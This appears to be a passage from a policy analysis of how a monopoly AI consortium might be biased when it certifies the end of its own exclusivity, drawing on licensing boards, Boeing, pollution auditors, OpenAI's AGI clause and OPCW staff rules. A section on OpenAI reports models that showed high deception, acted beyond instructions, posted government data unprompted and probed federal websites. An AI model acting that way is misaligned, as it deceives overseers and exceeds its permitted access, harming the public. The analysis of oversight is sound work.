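A consortium would share one of INPO's advantages, which is that its leaders would fear a disaster, but that fear would not stop them from ending the monopoly too late. The consortium would have no equivalent of INPO's chief executives' meeting, because no other director would be running a similar laboratory and losing money or reputation because of the consortium's mistakes.

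### Licensing boards that outlive their reviews

American states license hundreds of occupations and usually leave licensing decisions to a board. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth surveyed 1,790 of these boards in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). State law required 85 per cent of them to have a majority of members working in the occupation the board regulated. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), for which she spent years attending board meetings in Tennessee, she argues that boards are often strict about who may enter an occupation but surprisingly forgiving of licensed members who harm the public.

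The leading court case involved North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, beauticians and kiosks in shopping centres began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the businesses left the market.

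The Federal Trade Commission objected that the dentists were suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The dissenting justices thought that a state agency was immune whoever sat on it, and that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners had too much control.

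Badly done teeth whitening can cause harm, and dentists know more about it than shopkeepers, so the board had some reason to send its letters. The court asked who controlled the board, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone disinterested had reviewed the decision, and it did not have to decide whether the dentists were sincere. The same questions would be just as easy to ask about a consortium, whose motives would be very hard to establish. Enforcing a ruling against it would be harder, because a treaty body would probably have legal immunity and no equivalent of the Federal Trade Commission above it.

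Most states have also tried sunset laws, under which a board expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review of whether the public still needs it. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported that they had found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. States later reversed some of these decisions. Alabama, for example, stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

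Texas nearly abolished its State Board of Plumbing Examiners in 2019. The state's sunset commission recommended ending the board and moving its work to a general licensing agency. The two houses of the legislature could not agree on a bill, so both the board and the plumbing licence law were due to expire. Plumbers protested. In June the governor, Greg Abbott, used emergency powers to keep the board, saying Texas still needed plumbers to repair the damage from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier. The legislature renewed the board in 2021.

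Plumbers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Abbott also had a good reason to act. The commission had wanted to change who licensed plumbers. The bill's failure would instead have ended state licensing altogether, including for people who work on gas pipes. An exception was easy to justify because the sunset clause would have removed useful licensing along with the board. A treaty that let a consortium's security work and its exclusivity expire on the same day would invite the same response, and the members could easily find an emergency to cite as grounds for an extension.

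Lewis's finding that temporary agencies end sooner than others is more encouraging, but most of the agencies he studied had no profession depending on them. Licensed workers benefit from keeping competitors out, and they know exactly which vote to watch. A consortium's contractors and large shareholders would be in the same position.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Conflicts also arise when people certify what their own employer makes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, overseen by an FAA office of about 40. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

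Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made this software considerably more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, so officials did not appreciate the effect of the changes. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifying engineers. A congressional committee later published an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

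The crashes do not prove that delegation was at fault. Regulators had delegated similar work for decades while flying became very safe, and FAA engineers might have accepted the same mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to play down the software, since airlines wanted a plane their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. That pressure would have existed whoever signed the certificate, but delegation put many of the people best able to resist it on Boeing's payroll.

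In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers and forbade Boeing to interfere with them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees harder, but that opportunities for it remained. The FAA had also taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA doing the work in alternate weeks. This also shows whether Boeing's inspectors find fewer faults than the government's on the same production line.

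The FAA could take the work back because it still had inspectors who knew how to do it. It also had other manufacturers' aircraft for comparison. A consortium's assessors would face pressure from their superiors, as Boeing's engineers did, and could not take their skills to another employer while exclusivity lasted. Leaders who wanted to end exclusivity early would press assessors to overlook faults, as Boeing's managers had reason to do, and leaders who wanted delay would press them to find more.

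### The auditors of Gujarat

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing organisations that differed in many ways. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids this problem. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one if it disliked the report.

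*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with the regulator. About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions visited a random sample of the factories unannounced soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures agreed with these checks.

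Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories then cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the true levels.

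Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported much more honestly when the factory was not paying them. The improvement therefore did not come from choosing more honest auditors. This is probably the most useful result for a body whose staff would all have been carefully selected for integrity.

Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so the trial does not show how much each change achieved alone. Other research suggests that who pays matters. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had personally visited before.

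More checking does not always help. In a separate experiment published in 2018, the same four researchers worked with Gujarat's regulator to more than double its own inspections of a random group of factories, but pollution barely fell. The regulator was already using its judgement to visit the worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to factories with smaller problems that it was unlikely to punish.

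Competition among certifiers can make the conflict of interest worse. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, apparently because a driver who failed the test could go elsewhere next time. Having several rival assessors would therefore do little to keep assessments honest if the consortium could choose among them.

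### Without peers or a rival regulator

The findings about who pays the certifier carry over best to a consortium. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when they had a different employer and expected someone to repeat their measurements, without needing peers or a rival regulator. Repeating the measurements is the difficult part for a consortium. A second assessor, like any outside commission, would depend on the consortium for access. The second assessor could also make the same mistake as the first, because the law states the limit for a chimney but nobody has an agreed measure of safety for advanced AI. Extra pay for agreeing with the second assessor might then reward a shared mistake.

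The tendency to be easy on insiders and hard on outsiders would probably carry over to the consortium too, since stock dealers and dentists both showed much the same tendency despite having little else in common. But these cases are not a random sample, because the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission investigate organisations that seem to be misbehaving, and licensing boards that do their job are rarely the subject of long reports. The cases therefore show how the conflict can affect decisions, but not how often it does.

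The threat of government enforcement in DeMarzo's model would work here only if the member states kept their own testing team, with enough access and skill to do the work if the consortium did it badly. The team would be expensive and would seldom publish anything the consortium had not already found, so finance ministries would be tempted to close it. In the model, however, an idle investigator is a sign that the threat is working.

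INPO's methods transfer least well to a consortium because they require several organisations that run similar machines, understand one another's work and suffer from one another's failures. A consortium would have no such peers until other developers had been building comparable systems for some time, and by then it would already have issued the certificate that most needed their scrutiny.

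## OpenAI's power to declare AGI and end Microsoft's exclusive rights

The closest parallel in AI to a consortium certifying the end of its own monopoly is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, and until October 2025 OpenAI's board could decide whether it had. OpenAI never declared AGI, but the two companies rewrote the clause several times, which changed what each stood to gain from an early or late declaration.

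### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product to raise that money would have meant changing its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's announcement had described AGI in more academic terms, as a system that masters a field as well as the world's experts and masters more fields than any one person. An AI could fit that description and still fail the contract's test, for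 example by knowing more medicine than any doctor but being too unreliable to treat patients alone.

CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's statement that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The technology writer Siegler says that the board had to consult Microsoft, and calls the arrangement "a huge conflict of interest".

The clause also had a public-spirited purpose, which *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes as preventing commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI abilities. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if licensing went against its mission. The board could have declared AGI to keep a dangerous system off the market, but it could also have done so to get a better deal.

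In 2019 OpenAI had little to gain from declaring AGI early, because it had few products and relied on Microsoft for money and computers. Once its systems began to earn serious revenue, declaring AGI would have let it sell the newest ones without Microsoft's claims on them. Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration throughout, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company worried about a premature declaration.

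OpenAI could benefit from this power without using it. If a declaration would have cost Microsoft $20 billion, and Microsoft saw a one-in-ten chance of one, it should have been willing to pay up to $2 billion to remove the clause. Similarly, a consortium's director might win a larger budget from the member states by hinting that the certificate could come at a bad time for them.

### A test measured in profit

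In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test for AGI the year before (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

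The test probably came from the returns that OpenAI had promised investors. California Insider's report on the Musk trial describes a January 2023 memo that gave Microsoft a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. From 2025, the target would rise by 20 per cent a year on top of inflation. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion, not counting inflation. If the AGI test rose with the target, it became harder to pass each year.

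This version protected Microsoft well, since OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until the technology could generate the profits promised to investors. But it measured AI's abilities poorly, because profits also depend on competition. A weak system with no competitors could earn far more than a system that could do nearly all office work but had five equally good rivals. The test was also open to dispute because it concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI could have supported a declaration with an optimistic forecast.

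### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, which took the final decision away from OpenAI's board (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the restructured company, a stake worth some 135 billion dollars. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would also end with AGI, but neither had a fixed end date.

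An early declaration would therefore still have been worth a good deal to OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's share of revenue at roughly 20 per cent. On 10 billion dollars of revenue, OpenAI would have saved 2 billion. Microsoft would have lost that 2 billion but recovered about 0.5 billion through the value of its 27 per cent stake in OpenAI. The stake therefore reduced Microsoft's financial interest in delaying a declaration by about a quarter.

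The panel could verify a declaration of AGI, but the announced terms gave it no power to make one, so it would have nothing to do unless OpenAI made a declaration. This suited the contract, because OpenAI was the party with a reason to declare AGI too early. Like the smallpox commissions, such a panel would not help against an organisation that never asked for a finding.

Siegler asked who would be on the panel, and Transformer noted that its procedure and its definition of AGI were unclear. Without a clear definition, having an outside panel does not make it easier to decide whether AGI has been reached.

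On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence.

### Fixed dates

Two months later, the companies stopped using AGI to decide when their main obligations ended. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

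| Agreement | Test | Who decided | What a declaration would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's claim to later technology |
| 2023 | Can also generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's claim to later technology |
| October 2025 | AGI, with no published explanation of how to judge it | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights |
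| April 2026 | None for the licence or revenue sharing | Nobody, because the dates are fixed | Neither the licence nor revenue sharing |

Under the April terms, the timing of an AGI declaration does not affect either company's revenue-share payments. The panel arrangement had lasted only six months. The panel never had to consider a declaration, so nobody found out whether its members could have agreed on one or resisted pressure from either company.

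One reason to prefer dates is that AGI was so hard to define. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the clause was neither concrete nor easy to observe. In the column's example, a system's economic value would be hard to measure if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. The column also notes that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital. An investor trying to value OpenAI would want to know how long it had to give Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, and a term lasting "until AGI" made that hard to estimate.

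But the companies might have renegotiated even if everyone had agreed on what AGI was. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might break their contract. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest 50 billion dollars in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The April agreement let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider.

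The Amazon deal explains the timing and the end of exclusivity well. It doesn't fully explain why the companies also stopped tying revenue sharing to AGI, since OpenAI could have sold through Amazon and still paid Microsoft until the panel verified a declaration. Microsoft may have wanted payments that OpenAI could not cut off in return for giving up exclusivity, while OpenAI got a cap on the payments and a final date for them. The change is moderate evidence that both companies preferred a fixed end date to one that depended on a judgement about AGI, but it does not show that they thought the panel would have been biased.

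### Who held the exclusive rights

OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and so end Microsoft's exclusive rights. A consortium would hold both the exclusive rights and the power to end them. The commercial parallel would be closer if Microsoft had been able to decide when its own rights expired, and it would probably have been slow to find that AGI had arrived. The expert committee in MacAskill's draft treaty would answer almost the same question as OpenAI's panel, but the project would benefit from a late answer.

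The October 2025 agreement contained a small version of a consortium's ban. OpenAI announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below a computing threshold, though one far above the leading systems of the time. This limit applied only to Microsoft, which had agreed to it and received a great deal in return, whereas a consortium's ban would apply to companies and countries that had not agreed to it.

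As with air fares and satellites, a badly chosen date would also have done little harm. If 2030 was two years too late to end revenue sharing, OpenAI would pay Microsoft some extra money, and the two companies could estimate, negotiate and cap that risk. Fixed dates worked for them partly because neither company had to establish that AI was safe before the date arrived.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

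OpenAI also decides whether its own models are safe enough to train and release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This arrangement resembles a consortium running its own safety tests much more closely than the AGI clause does. In 2026 OpenAI chose to delay several times, although a company selling AI has reasons to move quickly.

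The first delays followed a cyberattack in July in which OpenAI's agents targeted the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

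In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Because the rule already existed, OpenAI's leaders had less room to make an exception for this model, though they still judged whether the rule applied. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible reason for a temporary delay, but requiring that the danger be ruled out before opening would have the same weakness as MAGIC's demand for proof.

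OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new requirements it had written itself. Four weeks later it announced another pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, they had found information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being asked to.

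On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

These decisions are more convincing than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI gave up time and money. Such sacrifices would be easier if competitors also had to wait, as they might under the shared limits on capability that OpenAI proposed in November. But OpenAI may have given up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before,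 so it had plenty of new products to sell. The shelved model was mainly supposed to be better at working without human help, and customers would not want to leave a deceptive model unsupervised. Commercial caution could therefore have led to the same decision as concern for the public.

Outsiders also learn mostly about the models that a company decides to stop. OpenAI would have less reason to announce that another model barely passed its tests because somebody lowered the standard.

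### What outside pressure may have contributed

Condon describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down. In July, employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for the means to slow down. OpenAI may have paused partly to reassure these people, or to avoid lawsuits and stricter laws. The White House posed little threat, however, because President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

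The date of the pause might help show whether OpenAI was responding to public pressure or following its own judgement, but the reports disagree. Condon places the decision to pause on 25 September, just after the disclosure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start at about 20 September. If the earlier date is right, the reaction to the disclosure cannot have caused the pause, although OpenAI already knew about some of the incidents and could have foreseen the reaction.

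Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access. If Radar Digital's start date is right, training had already been running for about three weeks. The public can do little to influence the terms of a restart if it learns of the restart afterwards.

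Outsiders had some independent information in September. The evaluator Transluce reported separately that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Government agencies could also examine their own sites. A consortium that kept its models on an isolated network would reduce the risk of such incidents, but its mistakes would leave outsiders less evidence.

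OpenAI's caution is evidence that developers do not always rush, but it is much weaker evidence that a consortium would end its monopoly on time. OpenAI delayed against its commercial interest, whereas delay would usually benefit a consortium. A closer test would be a developer whose own safety results obliged it to give up a profitable monopoly, and OpenAI has never been in that position.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring more closely. The protocols cover disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI announced the pilot less than two months after Transluce's report on the Department of Education website, a report OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet.

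## Rules that change what the consortium's people gain or lose

The founders of a consortium could put rules like those for OpenAI's outside assessors in its treaty. They could also add rules that OpenAI has less need of, such as what happens to the staff when the monopoly ends. In the threshold model, most of these rules change b, the private benefit of staying closed. A rule that removes a reason for delay can leave a reason for haste unopposed, so the founders would have to check whether each rule could lead the consortium to end its monopoly too early or too late.

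### What happens if nobody decides

A treaty has to specify what happens if the members make no decision. Exclusivity can lapse on a set date unless they renew it, or it can continue until they certify that ending it is safe. Either way, whoever wants the other outcome has to prepare a case, win the votes and take responsibility.

Suppose a certifier with no other private stake loses 5 by making this effort, with H = 90, D = 10 and w = 1 as before. If exclusivity continues by default, opening requires the effort, which has the same effect as a private benefit of 5 from staying closed. The bar rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the certifier opens in year 5 instead of year 4. If exclusivity lapses by default, staying closed requires the effort, so the bar falls to 0.85 and the certifier opens in year 3. Either default therefore biases a certifier who would otherwise be neutral. A default lapse would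 exactly offset the bias of a certifier with b = 5, but the founders would have to know the size of that bias in advance.

Voting rules can make the difference much larger. Suppose the earlier board of five, whose members have private benefits of −20, 0, 0, 5 and 10, votes once a year.

| Votes needed to change the default | Opens if exclusivity lasts until certified | Opens if exclusivity lapses unless renewed |
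|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | year 4 | year 4 |
| 4 of 5 | year 5 | year 4 |
| 5 of 5 | never | year 2 |

The default makes no difference under a simple majority with no abstentions, but under unanimity it almost entirely determines the outcome, because a single member can keep the monopoly for ever under one default or end it in year 2 under the other. If MacAskill's draft treaty required two-thirds of the votes to change the default, the United States could block the change, so it could keep the monopoly under one default and end it under the other.

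The UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a decision, has used both defaults. Its peacekeeping mission in Lebanon needed regular renewal. Hit 96.7's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission for a final time* reports that, after a compromise with the United States, the Council extended the mission only to the end of 2026, with a further year for withdrawal. The mission in Afghanistan also needs renewal. In March 2026 the United States asked for a review, and the Council renewed the mission for three months instead of the usual year, according to KabulNow's *UN Security Council Unanimously Extends UNAMA Mandate for Another Year* (2026). The Council granted the full year in June.

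The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which took over the remaining work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, has the opposite default. It continues for two years at a time unless the Council decides otherwise. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes Russia pressing for a firm deadline for transferring the Mechanism's work and most other members opposing one. Under this default, Russia had to persuade the others to set a deadline, whereas the United States could get its way in Lebanon by withholding its consent.

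These cases fit the theory, but the United States also has more influence than Russia, and peacekeeping is very different from looking after court records. The Lebanon mission had also lasted since 1978, so a renewal requirement does little to end an arrangement while the members still want to renew it.

A lapse would be most dangerous if safety research had stalled. At even odds, the expected harm is 45 from opening and 5 from staying closed. The fixed dates in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft carried no such danger. A consortium's treaty could make a missed renewal trigger a smaller step than full opening, such as one modest rise in the computing threshold.

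### Job guarantees and the body that remained

Staff with a secure future lose less when the monopoly ends. The treaty could pay for an orderly wind-down, protect pensions and promise staff later work, for example in safety research. This would weaken the bias towards delay, and it might keep people in their posts until they had finished the final tests.

When some governments did not pay their contributions to the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, many staff left, including senior people, and the tribunals could not fill the vacancies. The departures put the schedule for closing at risk, according to a United Nations budget document. United Nations officials proposed a bonus to retain the staff needed to finish the tribunals' work. According to a United Nations press summary of a 2007 budget debate, one objection was that the bonus covered every category of job, even though only some people's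 expertise was essential.

The UN General Assembly (2008) asked for contracts that matched the dates when the tribunals planned to cut each post, in order "to remove uncertainty with regard to future employment". Rick Cottam, head of the Yugoslavia tribunal's staff union, told IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, that contract extensions were not the "golden handcuffs" the union had hoped for. He warned that staff without redundancy pay might still leave early. A union leader would be expected to ask for more money, but staff had already been leaving before he gave this warning.

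Retention bonuses are riskier when the recipients help decide how long they stay. A bonus that grows each year gives them a reason to prolong the monopoly, while a fixed sum paid when the monopoly ends gives them a reason to end it hastily. The consortium could avoid both problems by paying the bonus at the end of each person's contract, whether or not the monopoly has ended.

Promising people later work creates a different risk, because that work may never end. The Security Council created the Residual Mechanism in 2010 as a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time. The *Evaluation of the methods and work of the International Residual Mechanism* (2026), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), found that the Mechanism's staff fell from 487 in 2021 to 234 in 2025 and its yearly budget from 97.5 million dollars to 60.2 million. But the Mechanism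 had effectively finished its last major trials and appeals in 2023, and OIOS judged its progress towards closing slower than anticipated.

One reason was that the Mechanism's president, prosecutor and registrar disagreed about when it should close. Another was that its statute requires three separate organs and branches in both Tanzania and the Netherlands, however little work there is. The Mechanism also depended on governments to take over its prisoners and archives. According to a United Nations meeting summary from June 2026, it "remains while the Council decides how best to conclude its work".

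Much of that work is real. At the end of 2025 the Mechanism was responsible for 44 convicted people, and its court orders protected 3,200 witnesses. Its prosecutors recommended that the UN Secretariat take over their work helping national courts, although they estimated that this would eliminate nearly all the posts in their own office. Some of them might have moved to the Secretariat with the work, but their recommendation is still evidence against the idea that the Mechanism survives only because its staff want to keep their jobs.

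If a consortium keeps a role after its monopoly ends, its budget should fall on a set schedule, and its structure should be able to shrink with the budget. Most importantly, the consortium should have no power over the computing threshold, because it could lower the threshold to bring the monopoly back.

### Seven years at the chemical weapons organisation

Fixed terms weaken the same bias because staff will soon lose their jobs anyway. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries obey the treaty banning these weapons, limits nearly all its professional staff to seven years. According to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's conferences, the limit was meant to stop the OPCW from becoming a career organisation.

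If people join at a steady rate and serve full terms, the average employee has three and a half years left to serve. Postponing the monopoly's end by ten years would give that person at most three and a half more years of work, while an official who expected to stay for another twenty years could gain all ten.

Limiting how long people can serve also creates other biases. Staff who must soon find another job have more reason to think about future employers, and many of the best AI jobs would appear only after the monopoly ends. A director in the last year of a term might prefer to leave a risky decision, and any blame for it, to a successor.

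The loss of expertise is much better documented. In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, had to leave because of the limit, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). They left at a bad time, because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during the pandemic.

The members have repeatedly made exceptions. In 2011 they let the director-general keep some staff beyond seven years until April 2016, a decision described in the OPCW text as a "one-time measure". They made further decisions on rehiring former inspectors in 2014, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Under the latest, a former inspector may return for up to three years if no other qualified candidate is available, and rehired inspectors may fill at most a fifth of inspector posts.

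Other staff got exceptions too. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might make it harder for the secretariat to do its job, and allowed up to three one-year extensions, for ten posts at a time. OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) describes wide support for modest changes of this kind, but some delegations blocked a general right to rehire former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage regions with few employees at the OPCW. The members agreed to such a right sixteen months later. OPCW (2025) lets former staff return once for another seven years, normally after a break of at least three years, in up to 20 posts.

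These exceptions probably kept useful people, but they also gave the director-general more power over them. An employee who hopes for an extension has a reason to please whoever grants it. A consortium director who wanted to delay opening could extend the contracts of scientists who agreed and let the others' contracts expire.

It is hard to tell whether the limit has made OPCW staff more impartial, because there is no otherwise identical organization without a limit to compare it with. Managers may also exaggerate the harm from turnover because they have to find the replacements. The director-general of the International Renewable Energy Agency made much the same complaint about turnover in the agency's *Staff Tenure Policy*, citing recruitment costs and lost knowledge. But losing 21 team leaders in a year would be serious for any inspectorate.

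A consortium would find it harder than the OPCW does to replace its staff. The OPCW can hire chemists from industry, but no one outside the consortium could legally have worked on AI above the threshold. It would make more sense to limit the terms of directors and certifiers and let the specialists who run the tests stay longer.

### Shares, bonuses and cooling-off periods

Forethought's draft treaty lets individuals as well as companies buy shares in the project, and it does not exclude the project's own staff. In the earlier revenue example, competition cut yearly profits from $400 billion to $100 billion, so an engineer with a millionth of the shares would lose $300,000 a year if the monopoly ended. If newcomers had to pay for licences and profits instead rose to $450 billion, the same engineer would gain $50,000 a year.

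The simplest rule is that nobody who works on the evidence or the decision may own shares in the consortium, its contractors or likely competitors. Investments that people cannot sell could go into blind trusts, which the ORBIT Act allowed for Intelsat's managers. The consortium should also pay no bonus for ending the monopoly or for keeping it another year. It would have to watch for bonuses that reward either outcome indirectly, such as one based on how much computing power a department uses.

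Flat pay doesn't remove the other attractions of the post, which mostly give people a reason to delay ending the monopoly. It may also drive away people who could earn far more elsewhere once the monopoly ends.

Cooling-off periods are meant to make those outside jobs less attractive. But if the restriction ends when the monopoly does, a researcher can gain 1.7 million dollars for each year the monopoly ends sooner, as the earlier salary example showed. A better rule would set the restriction's end date when the researcher joins. Someone who joined in 2030 for seven years, with a two-year cooling-off period afterward, could work for a competitor from 2039. That date would stay the same whether the monopoly ended in 2034 or 2036. It would also stay the same if the researcher resigned in 2032, so researchers would not rush to leave before the final tests. If the monopoly seemed likely to last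 beyond 2039, however, the researcher would again have a reason to want it to end sooner.

This rule is harsh on people who leave early, and the consortium would probably have to pay them while they waited. An exemption for safety work would let new developers hire the people they most needed, but companies would no doubt label many other jobs as safety work to take advantage of it.

Cooling-off periods and job guarantees have opposite effects, so adopting only one can do harm. Suppose a director values keeping the present post at 10 and expects a job offer worth 8 if the monopoly ends. The director's net private benefit from keeping the monopoly is 2. A cooling-off period would make the offer worthless, while a severance payment would give the director 8 whatever job comes next.

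| Rules in force | Private benefit from staying closed (b) | Bar for p | When the director opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.92 | year 4 |
| Cooling-off period only | 10 | 1.00 | never |
| Severance payment only | 10 − 8 − 8 = −6 | 0.84 | year 3 |
| Both | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.92 | year 4 |

The cooling-off period alone makes the monopoly permanent, though it looks like the more respectable reform. The severance payment alone brings the opening forward by a year, and using both leaves the opening date unchanged.

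The founders might still want both rules. The treaty sets the size of the severance payment, but companies decide how much to offer the director, perhaps in private. If the companies raised their offer from 8 to 30, a director under neither rule would have b = −20 and would open in year 2, while a director under both rules would still open in year 4.

### Tests chosen before the results

A consortium with a private stake can also bias the evidence without falsifying anything. In the earlier example, each pass on the yearly test doubles the odds of safety, say from 4:1 to 8:1, because an unsafe system passes only half the time. But if a consortium eager to open runs the test three times and reports only the best result, an unsafe system has a seven in eight chance of a reported pass. That pass should then raise the odds only from 4:1 to about 4.6:1.

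A consortium that wants to wait can add more safety tests. If a safe system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test by bad luck, it will fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40 per cent of the time. The consortium could then truthfully announce that the system had failed a safety test.

Fixing the criteria in advance weakens both tricks. The treaty, or a document under it, would list the tests, how often to run them and what counts as a pass, and the consortium would have to give the members every result. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds vote to agree a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures. That policy could also contain the criteria for opening.

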